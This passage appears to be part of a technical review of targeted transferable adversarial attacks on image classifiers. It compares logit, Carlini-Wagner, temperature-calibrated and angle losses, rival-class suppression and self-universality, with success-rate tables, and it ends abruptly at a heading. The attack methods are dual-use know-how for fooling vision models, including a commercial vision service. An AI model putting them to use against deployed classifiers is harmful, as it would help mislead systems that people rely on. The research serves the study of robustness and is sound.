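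A large part of TTP's advantage probably remains with VGG as the surrogate, since the logit loss reached only 13.2% from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, while TTP reached 45.8% from VGG-19. The comparison is rough because the surrogates and target classes differ, but extra steps and a better loss do not seem enough to have closed the gap.

The choice of loss matters for generators too. Weng and colleagues trained generators against ResNet-50 as in TTP, but replaced its matching losses with cross-entropy and used no images of the target class. Average success on four victims was 76.0% with plain cross-entropy, compared with 79.7% for TTP. Dividing the logits by 5 before softmax raised it to 90.2%. The generators trained with scaled logits therefore outperformed TTP by about ten points, even though they learned only from the surrogate's classification scores, which Naseer and colleagues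 had blamed for poor transfer.

Generators may therefore still be the stronger approach when the attacker has only one surrogate and has the compute to train a generator. *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks* introduces a generator that handles many target classes. Using a single surrogate, it reports an average success rate of 29.1% on six varied victims. The paper describes this as significantly better than the best gradient-based attacks, and the method as more than ten times as efficient.

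The code for the feature distribution attack (FDA) was not available, so Zhao and colleagues could compare the attack with the logit loss only in their test from random noise. When transferred from ResNet-50, FDA combined with cross-entropy reached 65.8% on DenseNet-121 and 48.1% on VGG-16, lower than the logit loss and even cross-entropy alone.

### What the logit loss leaves out

Because the logit loss depends only on the target's logit, it can improve even when the target gets no closer to being the top class. Take the photograph with logits of 4 for dog, 1 for aeroplane and 0 for teapot. A perturbation that raises both dog and aeroplane by 3 improves the logit loss from −1 to −4, yet the probability of aeroplane stays at 4.7%. Another perturbation raises aeroplane by 2 and lowers dog by 2. This makes aeroplane the top class, with a probability of 71% and a lower cross-entropy than the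 first perturbation gives, but the logit loss only improves to −3.

Weng and colleagues observed the rivals rising in practice. During long attacks on ResNet-50 with the logit loss, the logits of the strongest other classes increased considerably along with the target's. The last layer of the network suggests why. If an attack moves the features a small distance $\eta$ along the target's weight vector, the logits change by

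$$\Delta z_t = \eta\,\|W_t\|_2^2, \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, W_i^\top W_t.$$

The logit of any class whose weight vector points in a similar direction to the target's therefore rises too. For example, an attack aimed at one kind of aircraft would tend to raise the logits of other kinds. The target's logit still rises faster than a rival's as long as $W_i^\top W_t$ is smaller than $\|W_t\|_2^2$, which holds for every rival if the weight vectors have similar lengths. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that the margin kept growing even though the loss has no margin term. Real attacks cannot move the features freely in this direction, so the formula describes a tendency rather than what happens at every step.

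Another class may sometimes keep a higher score than the target. This could plausibly explain why the logit loss so often failed on its own surrogate in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, although they did not test this explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with diverse inputs, however, the logit loss almost always succeeded on the surrogate.

The logit loss also has no lower bound, while cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. The perturbation budget limits how high the target's logit can go on each image, but the attacker does not know that limit in advance. At a loss of −30, the target's logit could be far above the others, or another class could have a logit of 31, so the attacker has to check the other logits to know whether the attack has succeeded even on the surrogate.

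## Does the target's lead over other classes matter more than its score?

The logit loss contains no term for the other classes, yet the target's lead over them keeps growing during the attack. The loss could therefore succeed because of the target's high score or because of its lead. Zhao and colleagues credit the score and argue that an attack has no need to suppress other classes. Weng and colleagues credit the lead, or logit margin, because a wider margin on the surrogate should move more images across the victim's class boundaries. The disagreement affects whether an attacker should use part of each step to lower the other classes' scores.

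### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The C&W loss maximises the lead directly. For a targeted attack it is

$$L_{CW} = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -K\Big).$$

The gradient raises the target's logit and lowers the highest other logit with equal weight until the target leads by $K$. Once the lead reaches $K$, the gradient is zero.

Zhao and colleagues found that this loss transferred much less well than the logit loss at every $K$ they tried, although it should transfer best if only the lead over the strongest rival mattered. Raising $K$ generally helped up to a point and then hurt, while removing the cap worked about as well as the best settings. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a cap that the lead never reaches has no effect. Zhao and colleagues say the loss trailed cross-entropy early on because it converges slowly, which implies that it overtook cross-entropy later.

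*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), a paper on testing defences, points out that a margin loss is the sum of a targeted and a non-targeted cross-entropy loss. If $r$ is the strongest rival, the softmax denominators cancel:

$$-\log p_t + \log p_r = z_r - z_t.$$

Before the cap, each C&W step therefore combines a targeted attack towards $t$ with an equally strong non-targeted attack on the rival $r$. The cancellation that removes saturation also causes this equal weighting.

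The geometry of the last layer suggests a tradeoff between raising the target's logit and widening its lead. Suppose the weight vectors of the target and its strongest rival both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, as two kinds of bird might. Moving the features one unit along the target's vector raises the target's logit by 1 and the rival's by 0.6, so the lead grows by 0.4. Moving them one unit in the C&W direction, $W_t - W_r$, raises the target's logit by 0.45 and lowers the rival's by 0.45, so the lead grows by 0.89.

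The C&W loss thus more than doubles the gain in lead but cuts the gain in score by more than half. It leaves out features the two classes share, such as feathers and beaks, which the victim model probably also relies on. This would explain Zhao and colleagues' result, although their experiment did not measure which features each loss produced.

### Three ways to calibrate the logits

Weng and colleagues aimed to keep the margin growing. Their simplest method, already compared with the logit loss, divides every logit by a constant temperature $T$, so $\tilde z_i = z_i/T$. If ordinary cross-entropy saturates at a lead of $v$, the calibrated version saturates at $Tv$. The margin under ordinary cross-entropy levels off near 10, so a temperature of 5 should let it grow to about 50.

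The margin-based method replaces the constant with the gap between the two highest logits, measured afresh at each step:

$$\tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{\hat z_1 - \hat z_2}.$$

Once the target has the highest logit, its rescaled lead over the runner-up is always exactly 1. Its probability therefore stays below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, so cross-entropy cannot saturate. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a temperature. The attack presumably treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the loss would stop changing once the target led, and its gradient would be zero.

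The angle-based method drops cross-entropy. Apart from the constant $b_t$, the target's logit equals $\|W_t\|\,\|\phi\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the target's weight vector. The logit loss can raise it by turning the features towards $W_t$ or by making them longer. The angle loss rewards only the turning:

$$L_{angle} = -\frac{W_t^\top \phi}{\|W_t\|\,\|\phi\|}.$$

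The table gives Weng and colleagues' targeted success rates after 300 steps, in per cent. Cross-entropy with $T=1$ is the ordinary loss.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7 | 29.1 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
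| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 49.3 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 13.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 44.7 | 13.9 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 13.9 |
| Margin-based | 76.5 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 14.5 |
| Angle-based | 77.2 | 65.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 |
| T = 5 with angle | 82.4 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 2.3 |

Raising the temperature in cross-entropy increases the success rate on the easiest pair from 19.5% to 77.8%. With ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success peaks at a temperature of 5 or 10, then falls towards that of the logit loss at higher temperatures. The peak is 4 to 6 percentage points above the logit loss on these three pairs. Combining $T=5$ with the angle loss beats the logit loss by 10.6 points on the easiest pair and by 18.4 points from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. Adding the margin-based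 method to $T=5$ brings no further gain, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the two methods' similar gradient directions.

### Where calibration fails

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the angle loss does no better than cross-entropy, and Weng and colleagues do not explain why. Adding it to cross-entropy at $T=5$ lowers success on DenseNet-121 from 7.8% to 2.3%. At $T=20$ the combination reaches 13.3%, about the same as without the angle loss.

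The relative sizes of the gradients may explain this, if the combined attack simply adds the two losses. At $T=5$ the cross-entropy term may saturate on VGG-16, so that the angle term determines most of the later steps. At $T=20$ cross-entropy would saturate much later and could keep outweighing the angle term.

The angle loss is also weaker against defended models. In the journal version of their paper, Weng and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. The angle loss reached 9.5%, compared with 11.0% for the logit loss and 13.4% for cross-entropy at $T=5$. Against a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, a form of data augmentation, the figures were 31.0%, 37.9% and 39.7%, in the same order. The angle loss's advantage is speed. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached 38.9% after 20 steps, compared with 31.4% for the logit loss.

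Margin-based calibration has a different weakness. It falls behind the logit loss when the surrogate originally ranked the target class low. On Google Cloud Vision, it produced the target label for 12 of 100 images, compared with 15 for $T=5$ and 16 for the logit loss. Those counts are too close to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that calibration helps against a commercial service.

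### From the strongest rival to the average class

With calibrated logits, the pixel gradient of cross-entropy keeps its earlier form, but the rivals' weights now depend on the temperature:

$$\nabla_x J_T = -\frac{1-p_t}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i\neq t} q_i \nabla_x z_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k/T}},$$

where $p_t$ is the target's probability after the division by $T$. As before, the weights $q_i$ survive the sign operation and determine how the attack divides its downward push among the rivals.

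At a very high temperature, each of the $N-1$ rivals gets nearly the same weight. The attack then raises the target's logit relative to the average of the others. In terms of the features, the direction is

$$W_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq t} W_i.$$

Weng and colleagues note that the weight vectors of all the classes add up to almost zero. The other classes' vectors then sum to about $-W_t$, and the direction becomes

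$$W_t + \frac{W_t}{N-1} = \frac{N}{N-1}\,W_t,$$

which is the direction of the logit loss. On such a network, raising the target's score and widening its lead over the average class are the same thing. The logit loss is itself a margin loss, with the average class as the rival.

At a low temperature, the weights concentrate. The weight of rival $i$ relative to the strongest rival $r$ is $e^{-(z_r-z_i)/T}$, which goes to zero as $T$ does. The whole downward push then falls on $r$, and the direction becomes $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_r$, as in the C&W loss before its cap. The loss values meet as well:

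$$T J_T = -z_t + T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T} \;\longrightarrow\; \max_k z_k - z_t \qquad (T \to 0),$$

and the right-hand side is the C&W loss with $K=0$.

Suppose the strongest rival has a logit of 20 and the 998 others have logits of 5. At $T=1$, the strongest rival gets 99.97% of the downward push. At $T=5$ it gets 2%, about 20 times as much as any other class, and at $T=100$ it gets 0.12%, close to an equal share of 0.1%. An intermediate temperature of 5 therefore pushes a strong rival down harder than any other class while still spreading most of the push over the rest.

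These shares change during an attack. As the logits spread apart, a fixed temperature behaves like a lower one. If the gap between the strongest rival and the others grew from 15 to 50, that rival would receive 96% of the push even at $T=5$.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The derivation suggests that the two results do not conflict. The C&W loss and the logit loss correspond to opposite ends of one temperature range, and the best temperatures on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 fall in between. On this reading, Zhao and colleagues' result is evidence against widening the lead over a single rival class, while Weng and colleagues' result shows that widening the lead over many rivals helps, with some extra weight on the strongest.

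This reconciliation is an inference from the formulas. Weng and colleagues did not include the C&W loss in their comparisons, and Zhao and colleagues did not vary the temperature. Their results support it in one respect, since both the C&W loss and cross-entropy at $T=0.5$ were behind ordinary cross-entropy early in the run. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy reached 13.2% after 20 steps at $T=0.5$, against 27.0% at $T=1$.

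Later in the run, cross-entropy at $T=0.5$ and the C&W loss no longer behave alike. Cross-entropy at $T=0.5$ was still far behind after 300 steps, whereas the C&W loss seems to have overtaken ordinary cross-entropy. Their gradients have similar directions, but only cross-entropy saturates, so saturation itself probably does some harm. The temperature experiments cannot separate that harm from the effect of the gradient's direction.

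An experiment could separate them by leaving the target out of the sum:

$$L = -z_t + T\log\sum_{i\neq t} e^{z_i/T}.$$

This loss gives the rival classes the same weights $q_i$ as calibrated cross-entropy, but its derivative with respect to the target's logit is always $-1$, so it never saturates. Running both losses at the same temperatures would show how much of the gain at $T=5$ comes from delayed saturation. If the attack normalised every gradient and rounding were negligible, both losses would produce identical steps, and any gain from raising the temperature would have to come from a change in the gradient's direction.

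Weng and colleagues' plots are also evidence that the target's score doesn't fully explain transfer. For attacks on ResNet-50, the vertical scale runs to 175 with the logit loss but only to 120 at $T=5$, so the target's score probably ended lower at $T=5$, even though more of the images transferred. The angle loss also transfers better than the logit loss on ResNet-50, yet doubling the length of the features roughly doubles both the score and the lead without improving the angle loss at all. The direction of the features therefore seems to matter in a way that neither the score nor the lead captures.

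### Calibration in generators and non-targeted attacks

Calibration helps even more when training a generator. Cross-entropy at $T=5$ beat TTP's own loss by about ten points on unseen networks. With the surrogate included, cross-entropy averaged 92.0% and TTP's loss 83.1%. When Weng and colleagues trained the generator on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, these averages were 89.7% and 81.3%.

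The journal version adds the other two calibrations. The margin-based method reached 88.7% and the angle loss 94.7%. The ranking differs from that for single images, where all three were within 1.3 points of each other on the easiest pair. The angle loss also reached 93.1% on VGG-19, so its trouble with VGG networks arises when they are the surrogate rather than the victim.

Saturation may do more harm when training a generator. Each update to the generator's weights combines gradients from a batch of images, and under ordinary cross-entropy the images on which the attack already succeeds contribute almost nothing. Calibrating the logits keeps those images contributing, so the generator can continue to improve its perturbations for them.

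Non-targeted attacks gain little from these methods. In a 20-step test from ResNet-50, $T=5$ raised success on DenseNet-121 from 85.2% to 86.8%, and the margin-based method raised it to 87.4%. The formulas predict a small effect because the non-targeted gradient grows as the attack succeeds.

### Choosing the temperature

An attacker who calibrates with a constant temperature must choose it without seeing the victim's outputs. The best value depends on the surrogate and is around 5 for ResNet-50, 10 for ResNet-18, 20 for VGG-19 and 50 for VGG-16. Weng and colleagues conclude that shallower networks within a family need higher temperatures. Four networks are weak evidence for such a rule, and on VGG-16 the results at temperatures of 20 and 50 differ by less than a point.

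The choice of images seems to matter less. Weng and colleagues compared temperatures on 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The target was always the surrogate's second-ranked class. A temperature of 5 worked best in all three tests, with success rates on DenseNet-121 between 92.0% and 92.6%.

The spread of the logits may explain the differences better than the number of layers. If one network's logits are twice as far apart as another's, it needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, found that the standard deviation of the logits does vary between networks, and designed a calibration that takes it into account:

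$$C = \frac{\hat z_1 - \mu}{\sigma\,\tau}, \qquad \tilde z_i = \frac{z_i}{C}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits for the current image, $\hat z_1$ is the highest logit, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 2. $C$ acts as the temperature. If the target's logit is 20 standard deviations above the mean, $C$ is 10.

The formula keeps the temperature $C$ below about 16, because none of 1,000 logits can be more than $\sqrt{999}$, or 31.6, standard deviations above their mean. When the target's logit is at least 10 standard deviations above the mean, $C$ is between 5 and 16, close to the range in which fixed temperatures work best on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Weng and colleagues also tried $\tau=1$, which doubles $C$ for the same logits, and found that it performed much worse.

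Despite its name, the method does not put different networks' logits on a common scale, because doubling every logit leaves $C$ unchanged and so doubles the calibrated logits too. Dividing by $\sigma\tau$ alone would remove the difference in scale, but Weng and colleagues tested this and found it weaker, because $\sigma$ grows with the target's logit during the attack and flattens the probabilities too much.

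They compared the calibrations using a variant of diverse inputs that shrinks the padded image back to its original size. The table gives success rates, in per cent, averaged over sixteen networks. Each average includes the surrogate, and one also includes the surrogate's ordinary counterpart.

| Surrogate | Logit loss | T = 5 | T = 10 | Margin-based | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
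| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 55.7 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 60.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

Normalised calibration gains 1.9 to 4.9 points over the logit loss on the first three surrogates and almost nothing on Inception-v3. Its lead over a well-chosen fixed temperature is less certain, because elsewhere in the same paper what appears to be the same attack scores 25.3% from DenseNet-121 instead of 26.1%, which would put it behind $T=10$. Its main benefit is that one setting works on several surrogates.

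The gain over the logit loss also depends on the rest of the attack. Normalised calibration raised average success from 58.2% to 62.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate when it was combined with clean feature mixup, which mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's layers. When combined with the scale-invariant method, which feeds the surrogate progressively dimmer copies of the image, normalised calibration lowered success with all four surrogates, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Weng and colleagues suspect that dimming the image changes the size of the features, which interferes with the calibration.

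### The restoring effect and other strong rivals

A calibrated loss pushes down rival classes according to their current logits on the surrogate. The victim can still predict the original class even when that class has a very low logit on the surrogate, as when Inception-v3 recognised the bulbul after the attack. Zeng and colleagues call this the restoring effect. *Everywhere Attack* lists it alongside saturation, which is a separate problem. A calibrated loss would give the original class little weight in such cases, even though the victim would still predict it.

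Zeng and colleagues' main loss, $-(z_t - 0.2z_o)$, avoids this by penalizing the original class regardless of the surrogate's confidence in it. They also found that other classes to which the surrogate assigns high confidence tend to get high confidence from the victim too. To test this, they split the classes into those that ResNet-50 ranked 2nd to 500th, excluding the original class, and those it ranked lower. Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 assigned more confidence to the higher-ranked group, both before and after the attack.

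Pushing all the strong rivals down would create the problem that Zhao and colleagues warned of. When the target is a bulbul, the strongest rivals include other birds such as the jay and the jacamar, and suppressing them can weaken the bulbul too. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by removing the part of the rivals' gradient that conflicts with the main attack. If $g$ is the gradient of the main loss and $h$ is the gradient of the summed logits of ten strong rivals, the component of $h$ at right angles to $g$ is

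$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h\cdot g}{\|g\|_2^2}\,g.$$

The attack then follows $g + 0.5\,h_\perp$. To a first approximation, a plain gradient step along $h_\perp$ lowers the rival classes' scores without changing the main loss. Taking the sign of the sum disrupts this, because the two vectors then generally no longer affect the image independently.

Zeng and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps, using only the main loss for the first 150. They then chose the ten rival classes based on the image at step 150 and used the combined gradient for the remaining 50 steps. The table compares the percentages for the whole method with those for the logit loss.

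| Surrogate → victim | Logit loss | Suppressing strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The gains are 1.6 to 5.5 points on the first four pairs and negligible on the others. In an ensemble attack on four networks of different designs, with each held out in turn, the average rose from 65.0% to 67.9%. Suppressing other classes can therefore improve on the logit loss, contrary to a strict reading of Zhao and colleagues' claim. But the method differs from the C&W loss in ways that should limit the interference. It gives the original class a fifth of the target's weight, spreads the rest over ten classes and discards the part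 that works against the target.

### Later work and a 2026 benchmark

More recent attacks tend to keep the logit loss and change something else. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) alters the surrogate's features during the attack. Its framework is built on the plain logit loss, and the paper describes this framework as the most effective for targeted transfer. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) discusses logit calibration and the suppression of strong rival classes, but its own contribution is to attack many regions of the image.

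In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, Weng and colleagues' attack had no advantage over the logit loss. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 11.0% on the other twelve models and defences, compared with 11.2% for the logit loss, and the two were almost equal on the surrogate too.

The derivation predicts such similar results at a high temperature. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. If those weights produce logits that are less spread out, a temperature chosen for the older weights could be high enough to make cross-entropy behave like the logit loss. This explanation would apply only if the benchmark used a fixed temperature, since the margin-based method adjusts to the scale of the logits. The benchmark's default attack also has no random transformation, which may have hidden a difference between the losses. Clean feature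 mixup averaged 32.4% on the same twelve models and defences, almost three times the average for either loss.

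## What is gained when a perturbation works across regions of one image?

Wei and colleagues kept the existing losses but made the task harder by requiring the perturbation to push the surrogate towards the target class on both the whole photograph and an enlarged piece of it. They call this property self-universality, after the universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images.

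### Why universality might help transfer

The idea that universal perturbations transfer well comes from work on non-targeted attacks. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that patterns computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other tested networks on more than 53% of images.

For targeted attacks, Wei and colleagues rely on an explanation from *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues fed VGG-19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the three lists of logits. When the perturbation was universal, the logits of the sum correlated with the perturbation's logits and hardly at all with the photograph's. When the perturbation was made for that one photograph, the logits of the sum correlated mainly with the photograph's. Zhang and colleagues conclude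 that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, and that images act like noise added to those features. Wei and colleagues reason that networks trained on the same data learn similar features for each class, so a perturbation that carries the target's features should work on all those networks.

To test the link, they computed perturbations on DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy and added each one to all the other images in the test set. The score of the perturbation $\delta^m$, made for image $m$, is the number of other images that DenseNet-121 then assigns to the target class:

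$$U(\delta^m) = \sum_{j \neq m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x^j + \delta^m) = y_t\big].$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, and the bracket is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Every perturbation scored higher when they made it with the TMDI baseline than with plain I-FGSM. Because TMDI also transfers better, they conclude that universality and targeted transfer are positively correlated.

Two attacks are weak evidence for a general correlation between universality and transfer. TMDI differs from I-FGSM in three ways, and random resizing could improve both universality and transfer without one causing the other. A stronger test would take many perturbations from the same attack and check whether the more universal ones transfer more often.

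Wei and colleagues also found that adding a perturbation made the mid-layer features of different images more alike, especially with TMDI. Some of this similarity comes from how they chose the images, because they included only images that the perturbation had moved into the target class. Images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features.

### Universal perturbations from a grey image

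Researchers usually compute a targeted universal perturbation on thousands of photographs, but Zhao and colleagues used only a uniformly grey image. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they ran their usual 300-step attack on this image towards that class and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 test images. The table gives the average targeted success rate in per cent, measured on the same network that produced the perturbation.

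| Loss | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.1 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Logit loss | 65.9 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 4.7 |

The logit loss produced more universal perturbations on all four networks, and its perturbations also transfer better from each of them to other networks. This second comparison also supports the link, and here the two attacks differ only in their loss.

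However, the link between universality and transfer does not hold across surrogates. VGG-16 produced by far the most universal perturbations, yet ordinary logit attacks transfer much worse from it than from ResNet-50. A pattern can evidently dominate VGG-16's predictions on almost any photograph and still have little effect on a network of another design.

Photographs still help when an attacker has them. Using images from Pascal VOC, a dataset unrelated to ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues reached 74.7% on VGG-16 and 65.2% on ResNet-152, averaged over eight target classes, with a budget of only 10. Photographs worked better than white images or random noise, which suggests that images are more than noise to a universal perturbation.

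Zhang and colleagues' experiments also give evidence on whether an attack should suppress rival classes. For the target "sea lion", a C&W-type loss beat the logit loss on all five networks, by 1 to 10.5 points. They measured this on the networks that produced the perturbations, so it does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that the C&W loss does worse on unseen networks.

### Universal perturbations that do not transfer

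Zhang and colleagues' transfer results are evidence against a simple link. Their sea lion perturbation for ResNet-152 succeeded on 70.2% of images with that model but only 1.6% with VGG-16. The one for VGG-16 fell from 82.9% to 13.7% on the closely related VGG-19 and to 0.01% on ResNet-152. Non-targeted success after transfer was much higher, at 55% from ResNet-152 to VGG-16.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with perturbations made for a single image. They computed targeted perturbations of both kinds on a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, and tested them on a second ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. The single-image perturbations transferred more often for all ten target classes, even though the attacks that produced them ran for only ten steps.

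Park and colleagues also measured how much useful information the perturbations contain. They added perturbations to photographs, labelled each photograph with its perturbation's target class, and trained new networks on the result, so only the perturbations were related to the labels. Networks trained on single-image perturbations correctly classified 74.5% of ordinary photographs. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images, 34.3% with 16 images, and 23.2% with universal perturbations. A perturbation that has to work on more images seems to use fewer of the features that networks share.

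Universal perturbations did have one advantage that matters for transfer, which is that they still worked to some extent when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image. Single-image perturbations dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Neither group used random input transformations, and without these even a single-image attack hardly transfers between ImageNet networks. Their results still show that universality alone is not enough for transfer. Self-universality is a milder requirement because regions of one photograph usually have more in common than unrelated photographs do. The perturbation may therefore lose fewer useful features.

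### The self-universality attack step by step

At each step, the attacker picks a random square region covering a tenth of the original photograph (about 95 pixels wide in an image 299 pixels wide) and enlarges it to full size. The attacker then adds the current perturbation, without resizing it, to both the whole photograph and the enlarged region. Diverse inputs instead resize the photograph and the perturbation together.

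Both images go through the surrogate, and the attacker computes the classification loss for each. The attacker also measures the cosine similarity of their features in one of the middle layers. The combined loss is

$$L = J(x+\delta,\, y_t) + J(\hat{x}+\delta,\, y_t) - \lambda \cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(\hat{x}+\delta)\big),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\hat{x}$ the enlarged region, $\delta$ the perturbation and $f_l$ the features at layer $l$. $J$ can be cross-entropy or the logit loss.

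The last term rewards similar features. The two underlying pictures usually look quite different, so the main thing the images share is the perturbation. The attack can therefore make their features more alike by making the perturbation's features outweigh those of the picture. Zhang and colleagues describe a universal perturbation in the same way.

Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and took the features from the third of the four blocks in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, or from a similar depth in the other networks. They kept the rest of the TMDI loop and its usual settings, with 300 steps. The attack processes two images per step and takes 2.3 seconds to produce each adversarial image.

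### A method that fails at 20 steps

The table shows targeted transfer success rates, in per cent, after 20, 100 and 300 steps. "SU" marks the attacks that include self-universality.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy + SU | Logit loss | Logit loss + SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.1 / 39.7 / 44.3 | 6.2 / 27.8 / 54.2 | 30.4 / 64.4 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 63.9 / 75.5 |
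| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 18.9 / 27.6 / 29.4 | 3.0 / 20.2 / 45.4 | 22.6 / 55.1 / 62.8 | 16.6 / 55.9 / 66.9 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.2 / 3.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 4.5 / 10.1 | 2.7 / 7.1 / 9.6 | 2.0 / 8.3 / 11.6 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 12.9 / 16.7 / 18.4 | 2.6 / 17.6 / 39.4 | 16.1 / 39.3 / 43.7 | 12.8 / 42.9 / 50.2 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 8.1 / 10.6 / 10.6 | 1.4 / 12.6 / 32.4 | 13.5 / 33.0 / 38.1 | 9.3 / 37.2 / 45.2 |
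| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 2.1 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 12.0 / 13.7 | 3.3 / 13.8 / 16.1 |

After 20 steps on the easiest pair, adding self-universality cut the success of cross-entropy from 27.1% to 6.2%, so a test that short would have led anyone to reject it. It was still well behind cross-entropy alone after 100 steps but finished almost ten points ahead after 300. The attack gained 26.4 points in its last 200 steps and may not have levelled off, so 300 steps could understate what self-universality can do with cross-entropy.

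Even so, cross-entropy with self-universality is usually weaker than the plain logit loss. On the easiest pair, it reached 54.2%, while the plain logit loss reached 71.8%. The main exceptions are attacks on Inception-v3. With DenseNet-121 as the source model, for instance, cross-entropy with self-universality reached 10.8% and the plain logit loss reached 7.7%.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attack* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding self-universality to the logit loss raised success from 71.8% to 75.5% on the easiest pair, and by 6.5 points when attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50. In the paper's supplement, the standard deviation over three runs on the easiest pair was 0.8 points for the logit loss and 0.2 with self-universality, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain.

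The supplement also repeats the tests with a perturbation budget of 8. On the easiest pair, adding self-universality made almost no difference to cross-entropy's success rate after 300 steps (21.7%, against 21.8% without it), but raised the logit loss's rate from 40.8% to 45.7%. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, cross-entropy gained more, rising from 6.1% to 12.8%, while the logit loss gained only 1.5 points.

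In Wei and colleagues' ensemble attack, with three of the four networks as surrogates and the fourth as the victim, self-universality raised average success from 38.5% to 54.5% with cross-entropy and from 65.9% to 69.2% with the logit loss. The gain for cross-entropy is doubtful, because Zeng and colleagues reached 58.0% in the same kind of test with plain cross-entropy after 200 steps. The two groups' logit results agree within a percentage point. The groups may have combined the surrogates differently, since averaging the networks' logits is equivalent to averaging their losses with the logit loss but not with cross-entropy.

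### Which part of the attack helps

Wei and colleagues tested the two additions separately, using cross-entropy and averaging over all twelve surrogate-victim pairs.

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| TMDI with cross-entropy | 9.8% |
| With the enlarged region | 10.9% |
| With the enlarged region and feature similarity | 15.6% |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding similar features. Requiring the perturbation to work on a second picture added only 1.1 points alone. The complete attack averages 17.4% for the same pairs in the main results, so the settings in this test may have been slightly different, but the gap is too small to change the order.

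In attacks from DenseNet-121, smaller regions worked better than larger ones, probably because they differ more from the whole photograph. Taking regions only from the centre gave 33.0% on ResNet-50 and taking them only from the corners gave 33.6%, so a region does not need to show the photograph's main object. Allowing any position gave 39.4%.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the enlarged region with random noise, the success rate fell to 3.1%, below the 18.4% for plain cross-entropy. They suggest that noise makes it hard for the attack to converge. As with Zhang and colleagues' universal perturbations, the image to which the perturbation is added has to look like part of a photograph.

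### Why the logit loss gains less

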